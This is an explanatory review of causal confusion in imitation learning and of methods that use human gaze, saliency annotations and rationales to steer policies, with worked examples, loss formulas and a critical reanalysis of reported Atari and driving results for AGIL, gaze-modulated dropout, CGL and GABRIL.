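# Human gaze, attention annotations and language explanations as disambiguating signals for imitation learning

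## Why recorded actions do not show what the demonstrator was responding to

Imitation learning trains a robot, a driving system or a game-playing program on recordings of a demonstrator, someone who already does the task well. A recording is a long series of observations (camera images, or lists of positions and speeds), each paired with the action the demonstrator took at that moment. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what counts as doing the task well, which is hard for driving and most manual work.

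The plainest version is behavioural cloning, which goes back to work by Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith in 1964. It treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem. A policy, written π, is a function from observations to actions, in practice a neural network, and training adjusts it until its outputs match what the demonstrator did. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write the loss as

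$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(o_i), a_i)$$

where N is the number of pairs, o_i an observation, a_i the action that went with it, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. For a choice among a few actions, such as keys on a keyboard, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. For a steering angle or another continuous quantity it is usually the squared error. The demonstrator's reasons appear nowhere in the formula. If two policies predict the actions equally well from different parts of the image, their loss is the same, and the loss gives no ground for choosing between them.

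### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, which compares two hypothetical cloned driving policies with identical networks. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the indicator is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

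Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's action in the data but did not cause it, such as a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Testing on held-out recordings, the usual check in machine learning, does not catch this because the demonstrator is also driving in those recordings, so the light still accompanies braking. The link breaks only when the policy drives, because its own actions then control the light.

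An invented example shows how strongly recorded actions can favour the wrong cue. Suppose 1,000 frames of driving contain ten stops for pedestrians, and the driver brakes for 20 frames at each stop, or 200 in total. The brake light shows whether the pedal was pressed one frame earlier. At each stop, the pedestrian is visible for the first 15 braking frames but not for the last five. In another 30 frames, a pedestrian is visible on the pavement and the driver correctly keeps going.

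| Light | Pedestrian in view | Frames | Driver brakes | Driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | yes | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| on | no | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| off | yes | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| off | no | 760 | 0 | 760 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" fails on 20 frames, the first of each stop and the first after it, so it is right 98% of the time. The rule "brake when a pedestrian is in view" fails on 80 frames and is right 92% of the time. With the best probabilities each cue allows, the cross-entropy is about 0.09 for the light and about 0.27 for the pedestrian, where lower is better. The light predicts braking better because in 19 of every 20 braking frames, the driver was already braking one frame before. A policy that can use both cues is no more accurate than one that uses only the light, because the more common action in each row of the table is "brake" exactly when the light is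 on.

Suppose that policy drives the car and always takes the likelier action. When a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the frame falls in the third row, where the probability of braking is only 25%, so the car keeps going. Because the car has not braked, the light stays off and the next frame falls in the same row. The policy therefore misses every stop, even though on the recordings it got the start of a stop wrong in only 10 of 1,000 frames.

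*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example of a car that waits at a red light and moves off at green. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the recording at every instant except when the car starts moving, but if it were driving, it would never set off. Some of the paper's cloned policies for a simulated running robot failed in this way and never left the resting position.

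### More information, worse performance

Model A had all the information model B had, plus a dashboard, and did worse. De Haan and colleagues treat worse performance with more information as the telltale symptom of the problem. Their most realistic evidence comes from driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game *GTA V*. Two policies shared an architecture, but one also received the car's recent path. It predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, lower being better). When driving, it covered a distance of 145 against 269, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread on the collision figures is wide, at 5.7 and 2.6, but the policy that received the path did worse on all the driving measures.

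Robots show the same pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one gripper to the other, with six irrelevant cubes in the scene. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the six cubes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that a real robot used to pull a book off a shelf. The right motion depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations a white background accompanied the horizontal pull. The policy chose its motion based on the background, which led it to knock down the upper book, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

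Large pretrained networks can also learn to follow the wrong cue. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Well-known models such as π0 tended to do the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, so the error comes partly from the network and not only from the data.

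### The confounded test

De Haan and colleagues isolated this problem in what has become the standard experiment, here called the confounded test. They added the demonstrator's previous action to each observation in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appears as a small white digit in a corner of the screen. In the control tasks, it is an extra number in the observation, which the comparison version replaces with random noise. Both versions use the same network and demonstrations, so any gap in score measures the harm from the extra cue. With the digit present, cloning either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In *Pong*, the policy with the digit had the lower loss on held-out recordings but played worse.

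The digit's effect on performance varies considerably. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to 27 games and scored policies on a scale where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%. Plain cloning averaged 82.0% without the digit and 73.2% with it. *Freeway* scores did not change, and *KungFuMaster* scores improved. Adding the digit lowered the *Qbert* score by 8% in Park and colleagues' test, but by 58%, from 8,646 to 3,597, in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' test. Park and colleagues used demonstrations from a trained network, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues used demonstrations from people, but the set-ups also differ in other ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

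De Haan and colleagues call their own test settings synthetic, and their demonstrators were also trained networks. The digit is nearly perfect for predicting actions, useless for playing the game, and always in the same spot. The test also favours any method that uses gaze, because a player has no reason to look at the digit, whereas drivers do look at a real dashboard. But the failure occurs in unaltered games too. Park and colleagues found that a policy cloned from ordinary *Pong* relied on the score display and struggled once they masked it. A policy trained on the masked images coped with both versions.

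In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis. They point out that the learner in these experiments sees every variable involved, so there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network flexible enough to represent the demonstrator, cloning would reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They attribute the failures to feedback, in which an early mistake changes the next input and the policy drifts into situations the recordings barely cover. When they repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, they got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

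The invented example partly supports them. A network that can tell a pedestrian on the road from one on the pavement can split the third row into its groups of ten and thirty frames, and it brakes on time. But learning the distinction improves its predictions on only ten frames in a thousand, so training only weakly favours learning it. The car would also never release the brake, because the driver was braking in 50 of the 60 frames with the light on and nobody in view. Whatever the failure is called, the recordings contain very little evidence about the few frames that matter, and a person who points at the pedestrian supplies some.

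Extra supervision does not guarantee a better policy, though. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to type a seven-digit password and added a penalty that trained its image encoder to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which the task requires the policy to remember. Accuracy on the demonstrator's recordings rose, but the success rate when the policy ran by itself fell from 56% to 19%. A penalty based on human gaze also applies only to the demonstrator's frames, so a better fit to those frames is weak evidence of success until the policy has been run.

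The problem is harder when the demonstrator senses something that the learner cannot. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a walking robot. The demonstrator knows which way the robot faces, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Methods that ignored the causal structure succeeded almost 0% of the time. A person cannot supply the missing direction by pointing at things in the learner's input, but could still warn the learner not to rely on the compass.

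### Four ways to say what mattered

If an observation has n separate features, the demonstrator could have been responding to any of 2ⁿ combinations of them. De Haan and colleagues compressed each *Pong* screen to 30 numbers, which gives about a billion combinations. Their method narrows down the possibilities by running candidate policies or asking the expert for more actions. People can also indicate directly which features mattered, in four main ways.

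| Signal | What it can name | In the braking example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | a place | the eyes rest on the pedestrian | what about that place mattered |
| Saliency annotation (a marked region) | an object | an outline around the pedestrian | which property of the object mattered |
| Rationale (a stated reason) | a property, sometimes a rule | "she stepped off the kerb" | where this is in the image, and any reason left unsaid |
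| Feature query (a question about a named feature) | a property, or a rule if the question asks how it matters | "Does the dashboard light matter?" "No." | features nobody thought to ask about |

Gaze shows where the relevant thing is, but not which of its properties matters. If a driver looks at a traffic light, a policy that attends to the same spot will no longer brake because of the dashboard, but it may still learn to brake at every traffic light, whatever the colour. The sentence "I stopped because it was red" rules that out, provided the learner can connect the word "red" to the right pixels. A reliable yes or no about a single feature halves the number of possibilities, so 30 answers would settle the *Pong* case if the person answering understood what the 30 numbers represented. People mostly cannot interpret features that a network has learned.

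### From eye movements to a gaze map

Gaze is the only one of the four signals that people give off while doing the task. It is informative because human vision is sharp only in the middle, so people have to turn their eyes to whatever they want to see in detail. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) puts the sharp zone at the central one to two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a finger at arm's length. The eyes rest briefly on one place (a fixation), then jump quickly to the next (a saccade).

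An eye tracker delivers a stream of screen coordinates, and a network that processes images needs something shaped like an image. The usual conversion puts a smooth bump, a two-dimensional Gaussian, at the gaze point (g_x, g_y):

$$G(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-g_x)^2 + (y-g_y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The resulting gaze map has a value of 1 where the person looked, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ. Some methods rescale the map so that its values sum to one. Researchers choose σ to cover both the area the eye sees sharply and the tracker's error, and Zhang and colleagues set it to one degree. Many build the map from several neighbouring frames. A fixation then produces a peak, because successive gaze points land in the same place, while a saccade leaves only a faint trace.

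Viewing distance, screen size and tracker error limit what a gaze map can single out. Zhang and colleagues' players sat 78.7 cm from a game screen 64.6 cm wide and 40 cm high, so one degree of visual angle covered about 1.4 cm. In the 84-by-84-pixel image that the network receives, one degree covers roughly two pixels across and three down. The tracker's average error of 0.44 degrees comes to about 6 mm on the screen, which is accurate enough to tell a pedestrian from a dashboard but not a ball from the paddle it is touching.

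A larger uncertainty is how well a person's gaze reflects what they are responding to. A gaze point is a single location, while attention, as Zhang and colleagues note, may cover several objects at once. Using gaze to counter causal confusion also requires that irrelevant features not affect where the person looks. For example, a change in a dashboard light should not change where the driver looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state this as a formal assumption and concede that even experts get distracted.

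## Atari-HEAD: eye-tracked game play, used as an input and as a training penalty

Much of the early research on gaze in imitation learning used one public dataset, *Atari-HEAD* (Atari Human Eye-Tracking and Demonstration; Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2020). It contains 117 hours of recordings of four amateur players across 20 Atari games, with about 8 million actions and 329 million gaze samples. The games have simple graphics and at most 18 possible actions. In *Breakout*, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, while *Montezuma's Revenge* needs long plans across many rooms. Researchers still use the dataset. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026), for example, trains on three of the games.

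An EyeLink 1000, a laboratory eye tracker, sampled the players' gaze 1,000 times a second. The researchers calibrated it on 16 points before each 15-minute session and checked the same points afterwards. The average error was 0.40 degrees, slightly less than in the AGIL study. Players had to rest for at least 15 minutes between sessions.

### A game that waits for the player

Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second. In these sessions the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding a key down made it run at 20 frames a second. This was mainly to match each action to the frame the player was responding to. People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to what they see. In a *Breakout* example at full speed, the player responds to the ball 17 frames late, so the recording pairs "left" with a frame in which moving left no longer helps, and a policy trained on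 such pairs learns from wrong labels.

Slower play also changes the gaze data. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one player at full speed was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken, too soon for the player to shift their gaze. With the game paused, players can look at everything they need. One frame of *Frostbite* took a player a single fixation over 217 milliseconds, and a more complicated frame took several fixations over 1,158 milliseconds. The players also matched or beat the world records in eight games, although the record holders had no pauses.

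The dataset's totals suggest that real pauses were rare, however. Eight million actions in 117 hours is about 19 a second, just under the limit of 20, so players must have held a key down most of the time. At that rate, a reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds still spans five or six frames, compared with 15 to 18 at full speed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the *AGIL* paper that an action may depend on images and gaze from several hundred milliseconds earlier. Players may therefore have looked away from what prompted an action before they pressed the key.

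Recording in this way also requires a task that can be paused. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) gives this as a reason for not comparing AGIL with its own method, which is built for tasks that run in real time.

### Predicting where a player would look

A trained policy playing by itself has no human gaze to use as input, so methods that feed gaze to the policy need a second network that predicts it from the frames. Zhang and colleagues trained one such network for each game. Its input is the last four frames, downsized and converted to greyscale. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in the frames, and three deconvolutional layers turn the result into an image-sized map. The network is trained to match this map to the gaze map built from the recording.

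The network predicts gaze well, with an average AUC of 0.971 over the 20 games. AUC is the probability that the network rates a place the player looked at above one the player did not look at, so guessing gives 0.5. In the earlier eight-game AGIL study, a standard model that picks out visually striking patches scored between 0.35 and 0.69, which suggests that players look at what the game requires rather than at what stands out. In seven of those eight games, one 15-minute session was enough for the network to reach an AUC above 0.94. Gaze does differ between players, however. The correlation between predicted and actual gaze maps was 0.478 when the network had learned from the same player and 0.387 when it had learned from another.

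A predicted map contains only information already in the frames, so it can show the policy where players usually look in such a situation, but not where this player looked this time. One of Zhang and colleagues' arguments for gaze depends on that difference. In *Seaquest*, the player's submarine may face two identical enemies, one to the left and one above, and the recorded gaze shows which one the player is about to attack. If the frames do not show which enemy the player will attack, a predicted map can at best put some weight on both.

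### Three ways to feed gaze to the policy

Attention Guided Imitation Learning (AGIL) multiplies each frame by the predicted gaze map, pixel by pixel, which darkens everything far from the predicted gaze. The policy has two channels of three convolutional layers each. One receives the darkened frame and the other the plain frame, and the network averages their outputs before it predicts an action. AGIL includes the plain frame because players also act on things they remember but are not looking at. However, the plain frame also lets a misleading cue anywhere on the screen reach the policy.

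On the Atari-HEAD recordings, AGIL predicted players' actions more accurately than behavioural cloning, by about 7 percentage points on average. The largest gains, up to 19 points, came in games with many objects on the screen, where it is often unclear which one the player is dealing with. AGIL also scored higher in 19 of the 20 games, by 115% on average. But gains in accuracy and score were only loosely related. In *Breakout*, accuracy rose by one percentage point and the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1, while in *Space Invaders* accuracy rose by nine points and the score barely changed. Both *Breakout* scores are far below the human players' average of 440.

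Gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) comes from driving. Ordinary dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made the probability depend on gaze. If G is the gaze map scaled from 0 to 1 and p is the highest dropout rate, the probability of keeping the value at position (x, y) is

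$$K(x,y) = 1 - p + p\,G(x,y)$$

With the chosen setting, p = 0.7, the network always keeps the values where the driver looked and keeps values far from the gaze 30% of the time. When the policy drives, it multiplies each value by K instead of dropping values at random, so GMD needs a gaze map then too.

The researchers recorded people driving in TORCS, a racing simulator, and trained on two of five tracks. GMD made little difference on those two tracks. On the other three, it reduced the error in the steering angle by 23.5% compared with ordinary dropout when it used predicted gaze maps, and by 28.3% when it used the driver's real gaze. Drivers mostly look straight ahead, so the researchers also tried a fixed blob in the centre of the image, but both gaze versions did better. In live driving, the average distance between infractions rose by 58.5%.

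GMD has no plain channel, so it weakens a misleading cue more directly than AGIL does. But it drops each position independently. If a cue affects four positions in a layer and each has a 0.7 chance of being dropped, GMD drops all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so part of the cue usually gets through.

In the third method, the network learns when to use gaze. In *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020) point out that people take in almost nothing while their eyes are jumping, and that a fixation does not guarantee attention. They added a gate that outputs 1 or 0 for each frame and multiplies the predicted gaze map by that number. When the gate outputs 0, the policy receives only the frame. The gate learns from errors in predicting the player's action.

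Across six games, the gate used gaze in 7% to 37% of frames. In one stretch of *Breakout*, it stayed closed while the ball flew away from the paddle, when no move was needed, and opened as the ball came back. The gated policy outscored AGIL in five games and matched it in *Breakout*. It also beat a version with a random gate in all six games, so the timing of gaze use mattered, not just how often it was used.

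The comparison with plain cloning is less informative because the cloned policies were unusually weak. Thammineni and colleagues report 265 points for cloning in *Ms. Pac-Man* and 528 in *Centipede*, while Zhang and colleagues got 1,168 and 6,169 with cloning on recordings from the same dataset.

### How much of AGIL's gain comes from gaze

AGIL's second channel adds gaze, but it also makes the network larger. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by retraining AGIL's network with the plain frame in both channels. Scores for individual games are in the appendix to the paper's extended version.

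| Mean gain over cloning | 15 minutes of play | 300 minutes of play |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, plain frame in both | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| AGIL | 10.1% | 52.3% |

With 300 minutes of play, a larger network without gaze achieves more than half of AGIL's average gain. The results for individual games support gaze even less, since that network scored higher than AGIL in ten games, lower in nine, and the same in *Breakout*. AGIL's higher average comes from a few large differences, such as 330 points against 43 in *Venture*. With 15 minutes of play, the larger network adds almost nothing, but AGIL's gain is also small.

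### Gaze as a training penalty

Saran and colleagues' own method, the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), uses gaze in the training loss rather than as an input, so the policy keeps its usual architecture and needs no gaze map when it plays.

They designed it to allow for a known limit of eye tracking, which can't detect when people attend to something without looking at it (covert attention). A *Breakout* player, for example, can follow the ball with their eyes while keeping track of the paddle in their peripheral vision. Gaze is therefore good evidence that a place matters, but its absence is weak evidence that the place doesn't. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) studies this by training networks on Atari-HEAD to predict players' actions with and without the area around the gaze point, the rest of the screen and earlier frames.

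Saran and colleagues first checked whether agents that play well attend to the places people look at. They took agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the game score as reward) in six games, and measured each agent's attention by blurring one part of the image at a time and measuring how much its output changed. For every game, human gaze was closer to the attention of the agent trained on that game than to that of the other five agents. The margin was large in most games but tiny in *Phoenix*, where the *Phoenix* agent scored 3.55 and the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent scored 3.59 (lower is closer). In *Breakout*, the agent attended to more of the screen than people looked at. They concluded that a network should attend to the places people look at but should also be allowed to attend to others.

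CGL works on the output of the policy's last convolutional layer, which has many values for each position in the image. A filter first combines these into one number per position, giving a grid f (21 by 21 for behavioural cloning). A softmax then turns the grid into positive shares that sum to one:

$$f'_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_{ij}}}{\sum_{k,l} e^{f_{kl}}}$$

The loss compares these shares with the gaze map g, also scaled to sum to one, by means of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

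$$\mathrm{CGL}(g,f') = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\log\frac{g_{ij}+\epsilon}{f'_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual cloning loss and the new term, where π(a|o) is the probability the policy gives to the player's action:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log \pi(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CGL}(g,f')$$

Saran and colleagues chose the weight α from seven values between 0.01 and 0.9. In their experiments, they used gaze maps from the prediction network so that every method they compared received the same maps.

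The gaze value g multiplies every term. The penalty is large where the player looked but the network has little activity, because f′ is small there and the logarithm is large. Where the player did not look, g is zero and the term disappears, however active the network is. Saran and colleagues therefore describe the loss as not penalizing activity in those places.

That is not quite right, because the shares have to sum to one, so any activity elsewhere reduces the share for the place the player looked at. For example, suppose the image has only four positions. The player looks at the ball while covertly attending to an enemy, and a misleading digit sits in the corner.

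| Ball | Enemy | Digit | Background | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is by far the largest when the network ignores the ball, as intended. But a network that divides its activity between the ball and the enemy still has a loss of 0.71, even though the player also attended to both. Dividing activity between the ball and the digit gives the same loss, because the player looked at neither the enemy nor the digit. If the loss did not penalize activity away from the player's gaze, even indirectly, it would not discourage use of the digit. Any protection CGL offers against causal confusion therefore comes from the indirect penalty, which also applies to things people attend to covertly.

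### Gains, and the trouble with averaging them

With 15 minutes of play per game, cloning with CGL outscored plain cloning in 19 of 20 games, by 95.1% on average. With 300 minutes, it scored higher in all 20, by 86.2% on average. AGIL's gains on the same recordings were 10.1% with 15 minutes and 52.3% with 300.

The number of wins is impressive, but average percentage gains can be misleading. Suppose a method raises the score from 1,000 to 1,100 in three games and from 10 to 200 in a fourth. It gains 10% in each of the first three games and 1,900% in the fourth, so its mean gain is 482.5%. The fourth game dominates the mean because its baseline was close to zero. A percentage gain also has no upper limit but cannot fall below −100%. If one method scores twice as much as another in one game and half as much in a second, its mean gain over the other is (100% − 50%) / 2 = 25%, and the other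 method's mean gain over it is also 25%.

The published averages have this problem. The next table shows them recalculated from the scores for each game, first without the game with the largest gain and then as a median, which one extreme game has little effect on. "Cloning from observation" is a variant in which the learner sees only the frames and must infer the actions. The last row comes from the confounded test described below.

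| Comparison | Mean gain | Game with the largest gain | Mean without it | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIL against cloning, Zhang and colleagues | 115% | *Breakout*, 1.3 to 16.1 | 62% | 52% |
| CGL against cloning, 15 minutes | 95% | *Montezuma's Revenge*, 100 to 1,200 | 42% | 47% |
| CGL against cloning from observation, 300 minutes | 344% | *Centipede*, 184 to 8,391 | 101% | 11% |
| Motion maps against cloning from observation, 300 minutes | 213% | *Centipede*, 184 to 3,668 | 108% | 56% |
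| CGL against cloning, confounded, 15 minutes | 571% | *H.E.R.O.*, 110 to 10,038 | 100% | 49% |

A median gain of nearly 50% over cloning would still be a useful result. The 300-minute figure is more reliable than most, with a median of 57%, but it depends on how well the cloned policies played. In eight of the 20 games, plain cloning scored lower with 300 minutes of recordings than with 15. Its *Alien* score fell from 1,575 to 694, so CGL's 2,027 counts as a gain of 192%, but it would be a gain of 29% over the 15-minute clone. In *Venture*, CGL raised the score from 73 to 313, a gain of 327%, but the plain clone in the original dataset paper scored 286. The two set-ups differ in some details, but such a large gap between two versions of the same baseline makes a percentage gain hard to interpret.

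Moving objects attract the eyes, so a simple motion detector might supply everything that gaze adds. Saran and colleagues used the motion maps to control for this. They replaced the gaze map in CGL with the difference between the first and last of four frames, and tested both versions with cloning from observation. Gaze averaged 160.9% and motion 134.3% with 15 minutes of play, and 343.6% and 212.9% with 300 minutes. They concluded that gaze carries more information than motion.

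With 300 minutes, that conclusion depends on *Centipede*. Without that game, the motion maps have a slightly higher mean gain, and they scored higher than gaze in six games, lower in four and the same in ten. In the same tests, GMD beat CGL in eight games and lost in six, although its average gain of 211.7% was much lower than CGL's. Many of these policies also hardly played. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, all three methods scored exactly 210 in each of 30 episodes, which suggests that they repeated the same moves whatever happened on the screen. This comparison is therefore poor evidence either for or against gaze.

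### The confounded test

To see whether CGL reduces causal confusion, Saran and colleagues ran the test introduced by de Haan and colleagues. They wrote the previous action on the frames as text and trained both kinds of policy on 15 minutes of play. They added the text after recording, so it could not have attracted the players' gaze.

The text lowered scores by an average of 47.8% for plain cloning and 34.0% for cloning with CGL. On the confounded frames, cloning with CGL scored higher than plain cloning in 16 of 20 games. The extended version reports an average advantage of 571%, but the published version omits this figure.

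*H.E.R.O.*, the game behind the 571%, also gives the clearest evidence that gaze helps. Plain cloning scored 13,255 on ordinary frames and 110 on frames with the text. With CGL, the score fell from 19,023 to 10,038. The 9,051% gain means little against a baseline of 110, but CGL kept about half its score while plain cloning lost nearly all of it, as should happen if CGL directs the network away from the text.

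Elsewhere the benefit is smaller and less regular. Much of the difference between the two average falls comes from *Enduro*, where the score with CGL rose from 4.2 to 8.3 when the text appeared. Both scores are tiny, but the change counts as +97.6%. Without *Enduro*, the average falls are 46.5% for cloning and 40.9% for CGL. CGL lost a smaller share of its score than cloning in 11 games and a larger share in eight, and both policies dropped to zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The score with CGL fell severely in some games, for example from 377 to 20 in *Venture* and from 2,045 to 439 in *Alien*.

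The scores are averages over 30 episodes of play, not repeated training runs, so some of the differences between games may be due to chance. CGL also scored higher on ordinary frames, so its higher scores on confounded frames don't by themselves show less causal confusion. The drop in each policy's score from ordinary to confounded frames is a better measure, and by that measure CGL's advantage is small outside a few games. In 2025, Banayeeanzade and colleagues retested these methods on newly recorded players and found far smaller gains over cloning. CGL's average gain was 1.4% in ordinary games and 0.8% in confounded ones.

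## GABRIL: a matched comparison of gaze methods in normal and confounded Atari games

The retest that found almost no benefit from CGL was part of the evaluation of GABRIL (Gaze-Based Regularization in Imitation Learning), a newer gaze loss. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the same recordings to train GABRIL, six other gaze methods, plain cloning and one method that uses no human signal. They ran every policy in two versions of the same 15 Atari games, the normal one and one with an icon showing the previous action. Until then, differences in players, networks and tuning had made the published gains hard to compare.

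### A gaze map that spans several frames

People act on things they looked at a moment ago, and their eyes often reach an object shortly before it becomes important. GABRIL's gaze map for frame i therefore combines the gaze points from k frames before it to k frames after it:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left([x_{i+j},\,y_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\right)$$

Each term is a round Gaussian bump centred on the gaze point of frame i+j, with its width set by γ. Because α is below 1, frames further away in time count for less, and because β is below 1, their bumps are wider, to allow for objects that have moved. The map can include gaze from later frames because training uses finished recordings. The map is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

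For the Atari games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues set α to 0.7, β to 0.99 and γ to 15. The current frame then has a weight of 1, its neighbours 0.7 and the next ones out 0.49, with the weights halving about every two frames. If k is large, the weights add up to about 5.7, so the current frame supplies only 18% of the map. The bumps widen by only 1% per frame, but if γ is in pixels of the 84-by-84 image, they all start out broad. Fifteen pixels is 18% of the image's width, while one degree of vision covered only two or three pixels in the AGIL set-up.

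### The loss on the last convolutional layer

Like CGL, GABRIL compares the gaze map with the output of the policy's last convolutional layer, so the policy needs no gaze when it plays. Write ψ for the part of the network up to that layer, and φ for the steps that turn its output into a map. These steps take the absolute value of every number, average over the channels at each position, apply a softmax so that the positions' shares sum to one, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The gaze loss is the mean squared difference between this map and the gaze map, over N frames of M pixels each:

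$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i}\left\|\phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\right\|_F^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

The weight λ is 10 in the Atari experiments.

The squared difference treats stray activity differently than CGL does. The next table uses the earlier four-position image, in which the player looks only at the ball and a misleading digit sits in the corner.

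| Ball | Enemy | Digit | Background | CGL | GABRIL's gaze loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.087 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.480 |

CGL depends only on the share of activity at the ball, so it gives the same value whether the other half is spread thinly or sits entirely on the digit. GABRIL's loss is higher when that half sits on the digit. It therefore discourages a strong response to any single place the player did not look at, and a policy needs such a response to read the digit. It also discourages a strong response to the enemy, even if the player was following it in peripheral vision.

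The network cannot match a broad gaze map exactly, because its shares of activity sum to 1, while the gaze map reaches 1 at its peak and stays high nearby. The loss is lowest when activity concentrates near the peak, which partly offsets the width of the bumps.

### What Proposition 1 proves

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the loss with a short proof. They divide everything that shapes an observation into causal factors S, which a good player needs in order to choose an action, and confounding variables T, which may accompany the right action but do not determine it. A policy is robust if setting the confounding variables to different values leaves its actions unchanged:

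$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t)) = P(\pi(o)\mid do(s,t'))$$

The symbol *do* means that someone sets the variables by hand, as when an experimenter switches on a dashboard light without touching the brake.

By Proposition 1, the policy is robust if changing T does not change the distribution of the person's gaze, and if φ is invertible and reproduces the gaze map g exactly. The second premise means the network's internal representation ψ(o) equals φ⁻¹(g). The policy's action is a function f of this representation, so it equals f(φ⁻¹(g)) and depends only on gaze. Since changing T does not change the distribution of gaze, it does not change the distribution of actions either.

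If φ were invertible, as the premise requires, the policy would be robust but not useful. A driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so a car whose representation could be recovered from gaze would do the same thing at both. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the network must hold more information than gaze prediction requires, so φ will not be invertible in practice. Their own φ could not be invertible, since it averages all the channels at a position into one number.

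If the representation holds more than gaze, the extra part can also hold the misleading cue, and the proof does not cover this case. The loss limits how much activity the digit causes, but a later layer can amplify a weak signal with a large weight.

GABRIL concedes that the premise about gaze does not always hold either, but it is close to true in the paper's experiments. Players were told to look only at the screen, and episodes in which a player was distracted or played badly were discarded. The paper describes the icon as added to the training images, and if it was added after recording, it cannot have drawn the players' eyes. Because neither premise holds in general, the proposition gives a reason to try the loss, but experiments are needed to determine whether it works.

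### Two rivals: GRIL and OREO

GRIL (Gaze Regularized Imitation Learning) also uses gaze only in training, but it never touches the convolutional layers directly. Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, built a network with a shared body and two outputs, one for the action and one for the coordinates of the gaze point. Training minimises the sum of the two squared errors:

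$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\|\pi_{gaze}(o) - g\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\pi_{action}(o) - a\|^2$$

with both weights at 1. The idea is that features useful for predicting gaze will also be useful for choosing actions. Nothing stops the action output from using other features too. A single pair of coordinates is also a crude target. If a player is equally likely to look at either of two enemies, the squared error is lowest for a point halfway between them, where there may be nothing at all.

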